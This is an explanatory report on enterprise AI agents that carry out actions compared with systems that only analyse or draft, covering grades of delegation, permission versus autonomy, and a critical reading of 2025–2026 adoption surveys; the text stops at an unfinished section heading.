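# Enterprise AI agents that act, compared with AI systems that only provide analysis

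## The difference between analysis, drafts and actions

An enterprise AI agent is an AI model that a company has given software tools and some freedom to choose a series of steps towards a goal, such as paying a supplier's invoice or fixing a bug in a program. Companies also use AI more narrowly, to search documents, summarise them or recommend a course of action, and leave everything else to their staff. Both uses often run on the same language model, but an agent's mistake can take effect immediately, as when it makes a wrong payment, while a wrong summary has no effect until someone relies on it.

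The word "agent" does not reliably distinguish systems that act from those that only provide analysis. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no agreed definition and instead lists common features, namely some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps. It counts a web search as an action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent by its tools, which may run code, call outside services or message other agents. Under either description, a system that can only look up information may count as an agent. Surveys draw the boundary in other ways.

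AI systems fall into four grades, depending on who decides on an action and who carries it out. An insight-only system retrieves, analyses or recommends, and can change nothing outside its own output. A drafting system prepares a complete action, such as an email or a payment order, which a person must carry out. A system that acts after approval carries out the action itself once a person has allowed it. A system that acts alone needs no such permission for the individual action. The last two grades are both delegated action, in which the system changes the company's records or dealings on the company's behalf. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which proposes its own scale of autonomy for agents, says that failures "become actions rather than advice" at the level where agents start to execute tasks under supervision.

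### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in a context (its instructions, the user's question and any documents the surrounding software supplies) and returns text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a list of tools and a program that passes requests and results between the model and the tools.

Anthropic's developer guide *Tool use (function calling)* explains how a model uses tools. The developer first gives the model each tool's name, purpose and input format. One tool might look up a purchase order, with the order number as its input. The model receives these descriptions with the user's request. If a tool would help, the model returns a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and the input filled in, and the reply includes a flag indicating that it contains a call. The developer's software extracts the name and input, runs the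 matching code on the company's own systems and sends the result back in a new message. With the result added to its context, the model either makes another call or writes its answer. Anthropic also runs some tools on its own servers, where the number of rounds is capped. A task that reaches the cap is returned unfinished for the customer's software to resume.

Repetition makes the system an agent. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), a report on OpenAI's coding agent, describes all AI agents as a loop of this kind. The context grows as the loop runs, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and so exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. Perhaps only one of those calls, or none, changes anything outside the loop.

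To act on a bank account, for example, the model only sends a request, which other software executes or refuses. What an agent can do therefore depends heavily on the tools and permissions the company gives it. Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that the same model may have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another.

Read access lets a system look at invoices, contracts or customer records. Write access lets it change them or trigger effects, such as by altering a supplier's bank details, sending an email or releasing a payment. IMDA also considers whether the tools reach a sealed test environment, the company's internal systems or external services. It singles out computer-use agents, which operate a screen, mouse and keyboard and can do whatever a person could do with them. A list of such an agent's tools is a poor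 guide to what it can do, and the permissions of the account it logs in with matter much more.

Safin and Balta further divide write access by how hard the result is to undo. Drafts, pending records and editable fields are easy to reverse, while final submissions, payments and changes to an authoritative record are hard to reverse. They treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it, so a payment that a director approved is as hard to recover as one that nobody reviewed.

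### One invoice at four grades

Suppose a packaging supplier bills a manufacturer £12,400 for 2,000 boxes. The purchase order lists the boxes at £6.00 each, or £12,000 in total, but the invoice lists them at £6.20. The warehouse has recorded delivery of all 2,000. The manufacturer can pay in full, pay the agreed price and dispute the rest, or put the whole invoice on hold.

With an insight-only system, an accounts clerk asks whether the invoice is in order. The system reads the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record, reports the difference of 20p a box, and recommends paying £12,000 and querying £400. The clerk decides what to do, enters the payment on the bank's website and writes to the supplier. The system produces only the report and recommendation, and does not move money, update the books or send any correspondence.

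A drafting system does the same reading, then fills in a payment order for £12,000 and writes the email about the £400. The clerk still decides what to do, and may change the amount or discard the email. The clerk also carries out the decision by submitting the order and sending the email. Until then, the system has produced only two drafts. Even drafting may require a little write access, since a pending payment order is a new record in the accounting software. That record fits Safin and Balta's category of easily reversible writes, as does their example of a case note that a caseworker can amend before submission.

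A system that acts after approval produces the same order and email, then presents them to the clerk to approve or reject. On approval, it pays the £12,000 by submitting the order to the bank, sends the email telling the supplier that the manufacturer disputes £400, and records both in the ledger. It differs from a drafting system in who has the power to pay, although the clerk's work is almost the same, since both involve looking at a screen and clicking. A drafting system cannot release money, whatever goes wrong with it, whereas a system that acts after approval can, and is held back only by the approval gate, the point at which the action waits for permission. If someone changes a setting or the gate fails, the system acts without the clerk's approval.

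A system that acts alone compares the documents, decides on £12,000, pays it, writes to the supplier and updates the ledger. The clerk learns of the payment from a log or the supplier's reply. The system chose and made this payment itself. People had only made a general decision earlier, when they connected the system to the bank and perhaps limited the amount it could pay. The result is the same as after an approved payment, but the clerk had no chance to review it first and perhaps remember that the purchasing manager had agreed to the higher price by telephone.

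Grades apply to individual actions, so one system can work at several grades. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs human approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. IMDA also reports a case from Dayos, an automation company in Singapore that replaced its IT help-desk software with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be undone and how feasible human review was. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, involve no engineer, but the employee who made the request confirms the proposed solution. For another 30%, such as faulty connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, and an engineer must sign off before anything executes. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

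### Permission to act and autonomy

The four grades form a single scale, which hides that two things vary. Permission to act determines what a system can change, and autonomy is how far it proceeds without a person deciding or confirming its steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the system's capability and environment. It defines five levels by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

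A research agent might spend six hours on a company's contracts before a merger, choosing each search based on what the last one found, and then write a memo. It has only read access, so even if the memo is wrong on every page, it does no harm until someone relies on it. A short script with no AI that pays the rent on the first of each month makes no choices, but if the landlord's account number is wrong, it sends the money to a stranger.

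Safin and Balta rate each dimension on a separate five-level scale, and their examples show how much the two can differ. One agent continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard with almost no human involvement, but it cannot alter official records. Another can update a database or send a formal notice, but only when a human operator triggers that step.

Usage data offer some support for this, with reservations. Anthropic took a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' software, had Claude score each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Automated checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records for users who had asked for them scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are a model's estimates, and Anthropic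 could not tell which of the actions were simulations. Read-only access limits what a system can alter, but it is not a measure of safety. Retrieving a medical record changes nothing in the database, yet it scored well above automatically sending meeting reminders (1.7 for risk), which has an effect outside the system.

An agent's step count measures only its autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers and found that 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. The invoice for the boxes needs only six steps (three lookups, a payment, an email and a ledger entry), so an agent limited to ten could pay it before anyone intervened.

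An agent's autonomy and its power to act are separate dimensions, but each can limit the other. Safin and Balta argue that people have fewer chances to correct a more autonomous agent, so a company should give it less power to act. The argument is plausible, but it rests on design reasoning and two worked examples, and they present the trade-off as a qualitative guide. They also allow that a stronger model may safely work alone where a weaker one needed a person's approval, so the right balance for a given task will change as models improve.

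A system gains permission when it moves from drafting to acting after approval, and gains autonomy when it no longer needs that approval to act. A system that only provides analysis may have a great deal of autonomy or hardly any.

### The four-stage model of automation

The distinction between analysis and action is older than language models and comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They distinguished four functions. Information acquisition gathers data, such as the invoice and the purchase order. Information analysis works out what the data mean, for example that the supplier has charged 20p a box too much. Decision selection chooses a course of action,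 such as paying £12,000 and disputing the rest. Action implementation carries it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

That improved on an earlier scale by Sheridan and William Verplank, which arranged automation in ten levels along one line. STS Roundtable, a network concerned with the joint design of work and technology, points out that a single line can only represent cases in which more automation means less human control. Sheridan himself said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the published levels. STS Roundtable also criticizes the four-stage version for still implying that full automation is the goal. Any ranked set of grades could be open to the same criticism, since a company that keeps its invoices at the drafting grade may have chosen the best arrangement for its purposes.

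The table maps the four grades onto the four stages, using the invoice system as the case.

| Grade | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight-only | System | System | Person, perhaps with a recommendation | Person |
| Drafting | System | System | Person, starting from the system's proposal | Person, using the system's draft |
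| Acting after approval | System | System | Person, who approves or rejects the system's proposal | System |
| Acting alone | System | System | System, within limits that people set beforehand | System |

The system gathers and analyses the same documents at every grade, so the grades differ only in the last two stages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI models that write, defend and test software, keeps only those two stages when it adapts the 2000 model to security work. Its "approved autonomy" level is the same as acting after approval, because the machine prepares an action and executes it once a person has approved that particular action.

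Although a decision comes before its implementation, people hand over implementation to the system first. The decision formally stays with a person until the system acts alone. But a system that has narrowed three options to one recommendation has already done much of the selecting. The person may still have a substantial decision to make, or may only click to approve the recommendation.

### Hard cases

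An insight-only system can in effect decide which payments are made, even with no access to the bank. If a clerk receives 200 recommendations a day and follows all of them, a different recommendation means a different payment, and an error in the analysis reaches the bank account about as surely as if the system could make payments itself. *Separating Capability from Permission* says of agents at its advisory level that their errors may influence human decisions but that the agent does not itself act on its environment. That is literally true here, but in the terms of the four-stage model, the system has taken over decision selection and left the clerk only the implementation.

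A clerk who accepts every recommendation may still be checking them, because a careful clerk would leave the same record if the system were always right. Cases where the recommendation was wrong are more informative, and how often reviewers catch those errors has to be measured. IMDA suggests that companies monitor how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. Even an inattentive clerk limits the system, because payments can go out only as fast as the clerk enters them, and the clerk can stop.

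A model that only produces a score can still trigger actions without human review if other software acts on that score. For example, a model with no tools or write access might only estimate the probability that each invoice is fraudulent. Under a rule that someone wrote last year, the accounting software then pays every invoice with a score below 2% and blocks the others. Safin and Balta describe a similar deployment. A public-sector organisation receives a continuous stream of PDFs, emails and receipts, and its system classifies each item, summarises it and emails it to the responsible unit. Under one design, an expert confirmed every dispatch. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers dropped that check from the production version, which now sends an expert only the items with a confidence score below a threshold and emails the rest directly to the responsible unit.

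The system should be graded as a whole, including the model, the rule and the connected tools. The classifier only outputs a score for the rule to act on, but an agent's tool call is also just output that other software executes, so grading the model alone would make every agent insight-only. This system acts on its own whenever the score clears the threshold, which people set before the supplier sent the invoice.

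The last case can arise without a rule or a payment. Suppose the packaging supplier asks when the £12,000 will arrive, and a chatbot with read access to the ledger answers "Friday". If the clerk had asked, the answer would have been information that the clerk could check before passing it on. When the chatbot tells the supplier directly, the answer is a statement by the company, and the supplier may rely on it to ship the next order. The chatbot has then changed the company's dealings with the supplier without changing any record in the company's systems.

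The company also cannot take back a message the supplier has read. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and IMDA likewise contrasts a meeting, which an agent can easily reschedule, with an email to an outside party. Safin and Balta class the emails in their document system as reversible, but those go to staff who can correct a misdirected item. This does not conflict with the other two sources, because reversibility depends on who receives the message.

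Pan and colleagues found that 40% of the deployed agents they surveyed were used mainly by external customers. Their interviews suggest that such systems typically assist a human expert who makes the final check, so the share whose answers reach customers unchecked is probably much smaller.

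## How surveys define and count deployed agents

Surveys from 2026 disagree widely about how many companies use AI agents. Genpact, a business-services company, surveyed 2,005 executives and found that 79% had agents in production, meaning that the agents did real work. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which only about two in ten said their organisation was scaling agents. McKinsey defines scaling as expanding a technology's deployment and adoption beyond experiments and pilots. Both results could be accurate, because each depends on who answers, what counts as an agent, how far a deployment must have advanced, which group the percentage is a share of, and whether the survey counts companies, departments or employees.

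Suppose the manufacturer with the disputed packaging invoice lets one agent pay small, undisputed invoices and is testing another in its warehouse. It has an agent in production, but it is not scaling agents. A count of departments would include finance but not sales, while a count of employees might include five clerks out of 800 staff. The finance director would report the agent, but the head of sales may not know about it. If the survey leaves out companies that use no AI, the same number of companies with agents makes up a larger percentage of the total.

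### Companies, functions and the base of a percentage

McKinsey ran its online survey from 4 May to 8 June 2026. In the question, it defined an agent, in paraphrase, as a system built on a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. Read literally, this definition excludes systems that only provide analysis, but it includes both systems that act after approval and those that act alone, so McKinsey's figures do not separate them. Respondents had to judge for themselves what fit, and some would probably count a research agent that only reads documents and writes a memo.

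The survey's three figures for scaling agents are easy to confuse. At companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents were scaling agents in one or more business functions, such as IT or marketing. Among all respondents, about two in ten were scaling them across the organisation, but the highest share for any single function was 12%, in IT.

The 40% figure covers only large companies, and the share among smaller ones was 22%. The survey had 595 respondents from large companies and 1,035 from smaller ones, so the combined share is roughly 29%, before any adjustment for country.

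A company counts towards that 29% if it is scaling agents in at least one function, and different companies choose different functions. If three companies in ten each scale agents in a different function, 30% are scaling them somewhere but only 10% in each of those functions. McKinsey's percentages for its eleven functions range from 3% to 12% and add up to 84%, or 84 functions for every 100 respondents. About 29 of those 100 were scaling agents, so they averaged about three functions each.

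The two-in-ten figure comes from a separate question about kinds of tool. Respondents probably took "across the organisation" to mean a company-wide programme that had so far reached some departments. They cannot have taken it to mean every function, since nearly every organisation has an IT function and only 12% were scaling agents there. The question lists software coding agents separately, and about two in ten were scaling those too, so a company whose only agents write code might have answered no for agents in general.

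McKinsey asked about agents only if respondents' organisations regularly used AI, then recalculated the answers as shares of the whole sample. These AI users made up 1,521 of the 1,719 respondents, so two in ten of all respondents equals about 23% of AI users. The choice of base can make a much bigger difference for a single business function. If half of all companies used AI in IT, the 12% scaling agents there would be 24% of those using AI in IT.

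In the question about tools, 47% of respondents were scaling chatbots across the organisation, more than twice the share for agents. The 47% is not comparable with the 40% for agents, which covers only large companies and requires agents in at least one function. At large companies, 64% were scaling chatbots across the organisation. Most workplace chatbots answer questions or draft text, so staff still had to take most of the action themselves when using the most widespread type of AI in these organisations.

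### Pilots, production and scaling

Surveys report higher figures when they also count companies that are only testing agents, even if the respondents and the definition of an agent stay the same. Among large-company respondents, 40% were scaling agents and another 33% were piloting or experimenting with them, so 73% had at least begun. A year earlier, 27% were scaling agents and 70% had at least begun. The share scaling agents rose 13 percentage points, but a survey that measured only whether companies used agents at all would have shown a rise of just 3.

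Genpact's results have a similar gap. Of the executives it surveyed, 79% reported having agents in production, but only 20% reported broad and consistent use. A company can count as having agents "in production" with one agent in one team. If all the companies with broad and consistent use also had agents in production, about three-quarters of the companies with agents in production used them only in some areas or inconsistently.

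The meaning of "in production" can change even within one report. In March 2026, ChapsVision, a software company that sells AI agents and data systems, surveyed 740 executives at companies with at least 5,000 employees. Its enterprise-search business, Sinequa, reported the results in *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*. The text gives the share of respondents in live production as 51%, but a chart gives it as 76%. The chart shows 25% in initial production, 36% scaling and 15% mature. The 51% figure equals the scaling and mature groups combined, while the 76% figure also includes initial production.

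A threshold can also change between rounds of the same survey. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, surveys leaders of US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion every quarter. Its *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) had 204 respondents. The share of companies with deployed agents was 42% in *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025), 26% one quarter later in *AI Quarterly Q4 2025 Pulse Survey* (2026), and 54% the quarter after that in *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026). Two trade press articles, HRO Today's *Business Leaders Preparing for Agentic AI Transformation* and Blake's *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (2026), provide figures for two more quarters.

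| Quarter | Share | Companies counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 11% | Had deployed agents | KPMG |
| Q2 2025 | 33% | Had deployed at least some agents | HRO Today |
| Q3 2025 | 42% | Had deployed at least some agents | KPMG |
| Q4 2025 | 26% | Had deployed agents | KPMG |
| Q1 2026 | 54% | Were scaling or deploying agents, orchestrating them, or developing multi-agent systems | KPMG |
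| Q2 2026 | 53% | Were scaling agents across functions, orchestrating them, or developing multi-agent systems | KPMG |
| Q3 2026 | 62% | Were deploying or developing agents | Blake |

The fall from 42% to 26% in KPMG's survey seems more likely to come from a change in the question, the answer options or the mix of respondents than from a real drop in deployment. A real drop would mean that more than a third of the companies with agents withdrew them in late 2025, and that the number with agents then doubled within three months, which is hard to believe. Chance is also a poor explanation for a sixteen-point fall, because sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about nine points between two random samples of 204 leaders. KPMG compared the 26% with the 11% from the start of 2025, not with the 42% from the quarter before.

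The totals for 2026 also include companies that may still be building their agents. In the second quarter, 29% were scaling agents across several functions, 18% were orchestrating several agents across workflows, and 6% were developing or implementing multi-agent systems, in which agents work together. Without that 6%, the total is 47%. KPMG has published two values for scaling in the first quarter, 40% at the time and 33% a quarter later. Only the 40% is consistent with KPMG's total for that quarter, because adding 9% for orchestrating and 6% for developing gives 55%, which matches the total apart from rounding.

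The rise from 11% to 62% is therefore not a fivefold increase in one measured quantity. Deployment probably did grow, since McKinsey asked about scaling in both years and also found a clear rise at large companies. But KPMG's series is a poor guide to how fast it grew, especially from one quarter to the next.

### Agent washing and misclassified systems

Respondents can also be wrong about whether they have an agent. Vendors sometimes market chatbots or fixed automation as AI agents, a practice known as agent washing, and a buyer who trusts the label will report having an agent when surveyed. In ChapsVision's survey, 84% of executives said they encountered this in more than half of the evaluations they carried out. This figure reflects the executives' impressions, and they may disagree about what an agent is.

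Sinequa also found that 13% of these leaders chose an answer saying both that agent washing had no impact on their trust and that they could easily tell a real agent from an assistant or a chatbot. Sinequa overstates this result by reporting that only 13% could easily tell the difference. An executive who could always spot a relabelled chatbot, but had become more sceptical of vendors because of agent washing, would have had to choose another answer.

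A short formula shows how much such mistakes can inflate a survey:

Reported share = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Here t is the true share of companies with agents, s is the share of those companies that say yes, and f is the share of the other companies that say yes. The first product is the share of all companies that correctly say yes, and the second is the share that mistakenly do.

ChapsVision's survey asked executives which of six types described their most advanced AI deployment. Four were a chatbot, an assistant with curated knowledge, an assistant with broad knowledge of the company, and AI within a workflow that follows prescribed paths. The other two were an agent that carries out tasks autonomously and a group of agents that collaborate. Only 29% chose one of the two agent types, and excluding companies still investigating or piloting lowered the share to 24%.

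The true share, t, is 24%, and the reported share is 51%. If every company with a true agent said yes, s is 1 and 0.51 = 0.24 + f × 0.76, so f, the share of companies without an agent that said yes, is 0.27 / 0.76, or about 36%. Out of 100 companies, 24 would have an agent and say so, 27 would have none but say they do, and 49 would say no, so more than half of the yeses would be mistaken.

Setting s to 1 seems to follow from how ChapsVision counted, though it would normally be a generous assumption. Of the 51% of respondents who called themselves scaling or mature, 46% had one of the two agent types, which is 23.5% of all respondents. The 24% therefore appears to include only companies at those two stages and to leave out those with a true agent in initial production. If initial production counts, the reported share is 76% and the true share is at most 29%, so f, the estimate of how often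 companies misreport, is at least 66%, nearly double the estimate without that stage.

Misclassification also distorts trends. If the true share rose from 24% to 34% while f stayed at 36%, the reported share would rise only from 51% to about 58%. If the true share stayed at 24% but f fell to 20% because buyers learned to see through the marketing, the reported share would drop from 51% to 39%. Something similar might have contributed to the fall in KPMG's figure in late 2025, but KPMG's data are not enough to check this.

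The 24% also comes from survey answers. ChapsVision reclassified companies by what the same executives said they had deployed, and nobody inspected the systems. The result also depends heavily on which systems ChapsVision counted as agents. Of the respondents who were scaling or mature, 26% had AI in a workflow with prescribed paths. Counting those as agents would raise the true share to about 37% and lower f to about 23%.

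There is a good case for counting some workflows with prescribed paths, at least when the concern is delegated action, because they may still have permission to pay invoices. Sinequa describes all the deployments below its two agent types as knowledge-retrieval systems that cannot take actions in the world, but this need not be true of a workflow. ChapsVision separates systems by autonomy, so its categories don't measure how many companies let AI change their records or move their money.

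ChapsVision also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells agents, so it benefits if buyers believe that most rival products are mislabelled and that most companies still lack a true agent. Its report also recommends spending on better ways to connect agents to company knowledge, which is close to what Sinequa sells. This interest doesn't make the 24% wrong, and confusion over the word "agent" would produce the basic finding that far fewer executives describe an agent than claim to have one. The same confusion appears in the survey's chart of where companies run agents, which gives 78% for IT operations and cybersecurity. That is more than three times the share with a true agent in production, whereas McKinsey found 12% scaling agents in IT.

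### Who answers

The choice of respondents can raise a survey's figures. ChapsVision accepted only people directly involved in implementing, overseeing or planning AI, so a company with no AI work was unlikely to have anyone who qualified. KPMG questions senior leaders at large companies. McKinsey accepts staff at all levels, but of the roughly 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own work, 654 held C-level posts such as chief executive. McKinsey also weights answers by each country's share of world economic output. This keeps countries with many respondents from dominating the result, but it does not correct for bias if people whose companies are keen on AI are more likely to respond.

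The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers business conditions in general and includes a few questions on AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, drawn from all non-farm employers with receipts of at least $1,000. The Bureau asks each one to respond every 12 weeks for a year. From November 2025 to early 2026, it added a supplement with detailed questions about AI. The working paper, which covers that supplement, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function.

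About 117,000 businesses answered during the supplement, a response rate of around 10%. With that many answers, random error is very small, but the businesses that didn't reply may still differ from those that did. If 18% of respondents used AI and only 15% of the rest did, the share for the whole sample would be 15.3%. Still, the Bureau drew its sample from all employers and asked about much more than AI, so a company's interest in AI probably had less influence on whether it replied.

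The 18% mostly reflects small firms, because most firms are small. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the figure to 32%. For example, if nine companies have ten employees each and no AI, and a tenth has 910 employees and AI in one department of 90, then only 10% of the companies use AI, but 91% of employees work for a company that does. At most 9% of employees use it themselves.

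Real surveys differ even more. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) compares three results from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. A household survey found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for work. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions executives, found that firms using AI employed 78% of the labour force. Allen thinks the results differ mainly because the surveys sample and count different things. Firms with at least 250 employees are the heaviest users of AI, and they make up 0.9% of US firms but 56% of employment.

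Weighting by employees explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%. The Census supplement's employment-weighted figure is 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points. Both surveys covered roughly the same months, and their weighted figures estimate much the same thing, so the rest must come largely from differences in sampling, questions and respondents. Allen suggests that Census respondents may take the question to mean substantial use, that executives may know more about their firm's AI, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to report some AI use. About 10 or 11% of Census respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI.

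Surveys of agents mostly question executives, so their results also depend on what executives know and the pressure they are under. The Census supplement found that only 50 to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI of any kind. KPMG's figure for early 2026, 54% of companies across the economy with at least $1 billion in revenue, is supposed to count only agents. The two groups of companies differ, but agents are a subset of AI, and it would be surprising if they were as common at large companies generally as all AI is in the industries that use it most.

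### The Census Bureau's change of wording

The Census series also has a break, because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about use in any business function. A factory that used AI only to write advertisements could correctly answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Allen reports that use grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a level of just under 10%. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US research organisation, reports that the first reading under the new wording was 17.3%. Most of that two-month increase must come from the change in wording.

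The size of the break varies by industry. Among the five large industries Allen examined, reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing but by only 47% in professional services, where the service is often writing and analysis. So no single correction can join the old and new series, and a chart that plots them as one continuous line through November 2025 shows a false surge.

Readings since the change are comparable with each other. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, and reached 19.8% in the period ending on 3 May. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37%. The latest figure, 25.0%, comes from a December Goldman Sachs report based on the Census survey, cited in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Lichtenberg adds that another 28.2%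 expected to use AI within six months. Use has therefore grown by nearly eight points in about a year under the same question, and businesses have adopted AI slightly faster than they predicted. These figures don't measure how much of the new use involves agents.

### What the Census survey asks about agents

The supplement does not cover agents in the sense used here. In the questionnaire (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, 2025), the word appears only in "virtual agents", which is listed with machine learning, voice recognition and others as an example of AI. A business whose only AI is a customer-service chatbot could answer yes. No question covers whether a system can change records, send messages or make payments, or whether a person must approve its actions.

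The questions on generative AI come closer to separating agents from analysis tools, since they cover what employees use it for. Bonney and colleagues found that, of the firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. These uses mostly provide analysis or drafts. But the answer options describe kinds of work, such as customer support and software coding, so the same answer could cover both an assistant that suggests a reply and an agent that sends it.

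Another result, from the supplement, seems to separate AI that helps people from AI that acts for them. Of the firms that used AI, 66% reported only augmentation, meaning that AI supplemented or enhanced employees' tasks. The rest had used it to perform tasks that employees used to do, to introduce new tasks, or for none of these. Of the firms where AI had taken over employees' tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

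These answers describe the effect on employees' tasks, not who carries out an action. An accounts clerk whose agent pays each invoice after approval and one whose system only summarises invoices might both reasonably say that AI enhances their work. A chatbot that answers questions a receptionist used to handle has taken over an employee's task, even if it has only read access. The 66% and the remaining 34% are therefore not the shares of AI users with insight-only systems and with agents. To estimate those shares, a survey would have to ask what the AI may do without a person's permission.

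## What companies allow their agents to do, and why

Few surveys cover what a company's agents may do without a person's permission. In a May 2026 survey of 60 large American companies, none fully allowed an agent to act by itself. In a survey of financial companies a few months earlier, 93% of those with agents gave them some autonomy. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first survey covered permission to act and the second covered autonomy.

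### Look-up access at large goods companies

*Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), a survey by the research arm of the trade publisher PYMNTS, found the tightest limits on agents. It covered 60 senior technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Every wholesale company, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction companies limited agents to looking things up, so an agent could retrieve an invoice but not pay it. Only 5% of retailers let agents carry out actions, and they required human approval. The remaining 15% of construction companies gave agents no access.

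The wholesalers refused to let agents act, but they used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks that PYMNTS tracked, and three-quarters of them used it to generate contracts and proposals. They were also the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as their five-year goal, so their refusal may be temporary.

The percentages are all multiples of five, which would fit a sample of about 20 companies in each of the three industries. If so, the 5% of retailers is a single company.

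Finding no autonomous agents in a sample of 60 does not mean that no such company has them. If a share p of all comparable companies allowed autonomous action, the probability that a random sample of 60 would include none of them is:

(1 − p)^60

If 5% of companies allowed more than look-up access, the chance of finding none of them in a random sample of 60 would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. By the usual 95% standard, the true share could therefore be as high as about 5%. A share of 2% would be easy to miss, since 30% of random samples would contain no such company. For one industry with 20 respondents, the limit rises to about 14%, so even if all the wholesalers surveyed gave the same answer, roughly one wholesaler in seven could still allow more than look-up access.

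This calculation assumes a random sample, and nothing suggests that this one was random. PYMNTS describes the executives only by their job, country and company size. If executives wary of agents were more likely to take part, the true share could be well above 5%. The article also describes the answers both as the access companies "limit" agents to and as the access they "would grant". If the survey asked what companies would grant, some answers could have come from executives whose companies have no agents.

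Two earlier surveys show how much such results can change in three months. In August 2025, 98% of 60 chief product officers were unwilling to give agents action-level access to core systems, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Agentic AI Finds a Foothold in the Automated Enterprise* (2025). PYMNTS Intelligence's *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026) reported that by November, 63% of 60 chief product officers refused agents meaningful autonomy.

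If opinion had stayed the same, two random samples would almost never show so large a fall. But the two groups of companies were different. Judging by the percentages for each sector, there were 23 service companies in August and 16 in November, and about seven of the 31 goods companies in November were open to some autonomy. By May 2026, only one of about 60 goods companies allowed any execution. It is unlikely that so many companies changed their minds twice in nine months. The surveys also differed in their wording and in the jobs of the people who answered. Chief product officers answered in 2025, and technology executives, who may have to deal with the consequences when an agent damages a system, answered in 2026.

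### What "some autonomy" means at financial companies

The 93% comes from *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026) by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud and AI security. The alliance found that 62% of respondents' organisations were deploying agents. Of the organisations using agents, 93% granted them "some form of autonomy", but only 38% granted conditional or high autonomy. That 38% is about 24% of all respondents, which is a much better starting point for a comparison with PYMNTS.

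Others sometimes drop the words "some form of" when they repeat the figure. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, wrote of "some level of autonomy", but its sister site CIO Dive reported that 93% of the firms were giving their agents autonomy. A reader could easily take this to mean that nearly all of them let agents act alone.

The 62% figure is also loose, because some of the "deployed" agents were presumably pilots. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026) reports that 35% of organisations were actively implementing AI in production and another 9% had reached advanced adoption, a total of 44%. Most of the rest were exploring AI or running pilots. Agents are a kind of AI, so at least 18% of respondents must have reported deploying agents while also reporting that their organisation had no AI in production.

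The survey ran from 15 January to 1 March 2026 and received 340 responses from people working on cloud computing, AI, security, compliance or risk at financial companies worldwide. The Cloud Security Alliance recruited them through its members, a working group, partner organisations and industry events, so they were probably more involved with AI security than financial staff in general. Several respondents could also work for the same bank. Anjuna, which sells software for controlling agents, commissioned the survey and would benefit if companies believed that agents were gaining autonomy faster than the means to control them were developing.

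The difference in the questions explains much of the conflict with PYMNTS. A company whose agents work independently but can only read data could be counted both in the 93% and among the companies that forbid execution. But at least some agents with conditional or high autonomy can presumably carry out actions, so the differences in sector and sample probably matter too. A survey of financial companies that asks separately about execution gives a better idea of how much they matter.

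### The UK regulators' graded question

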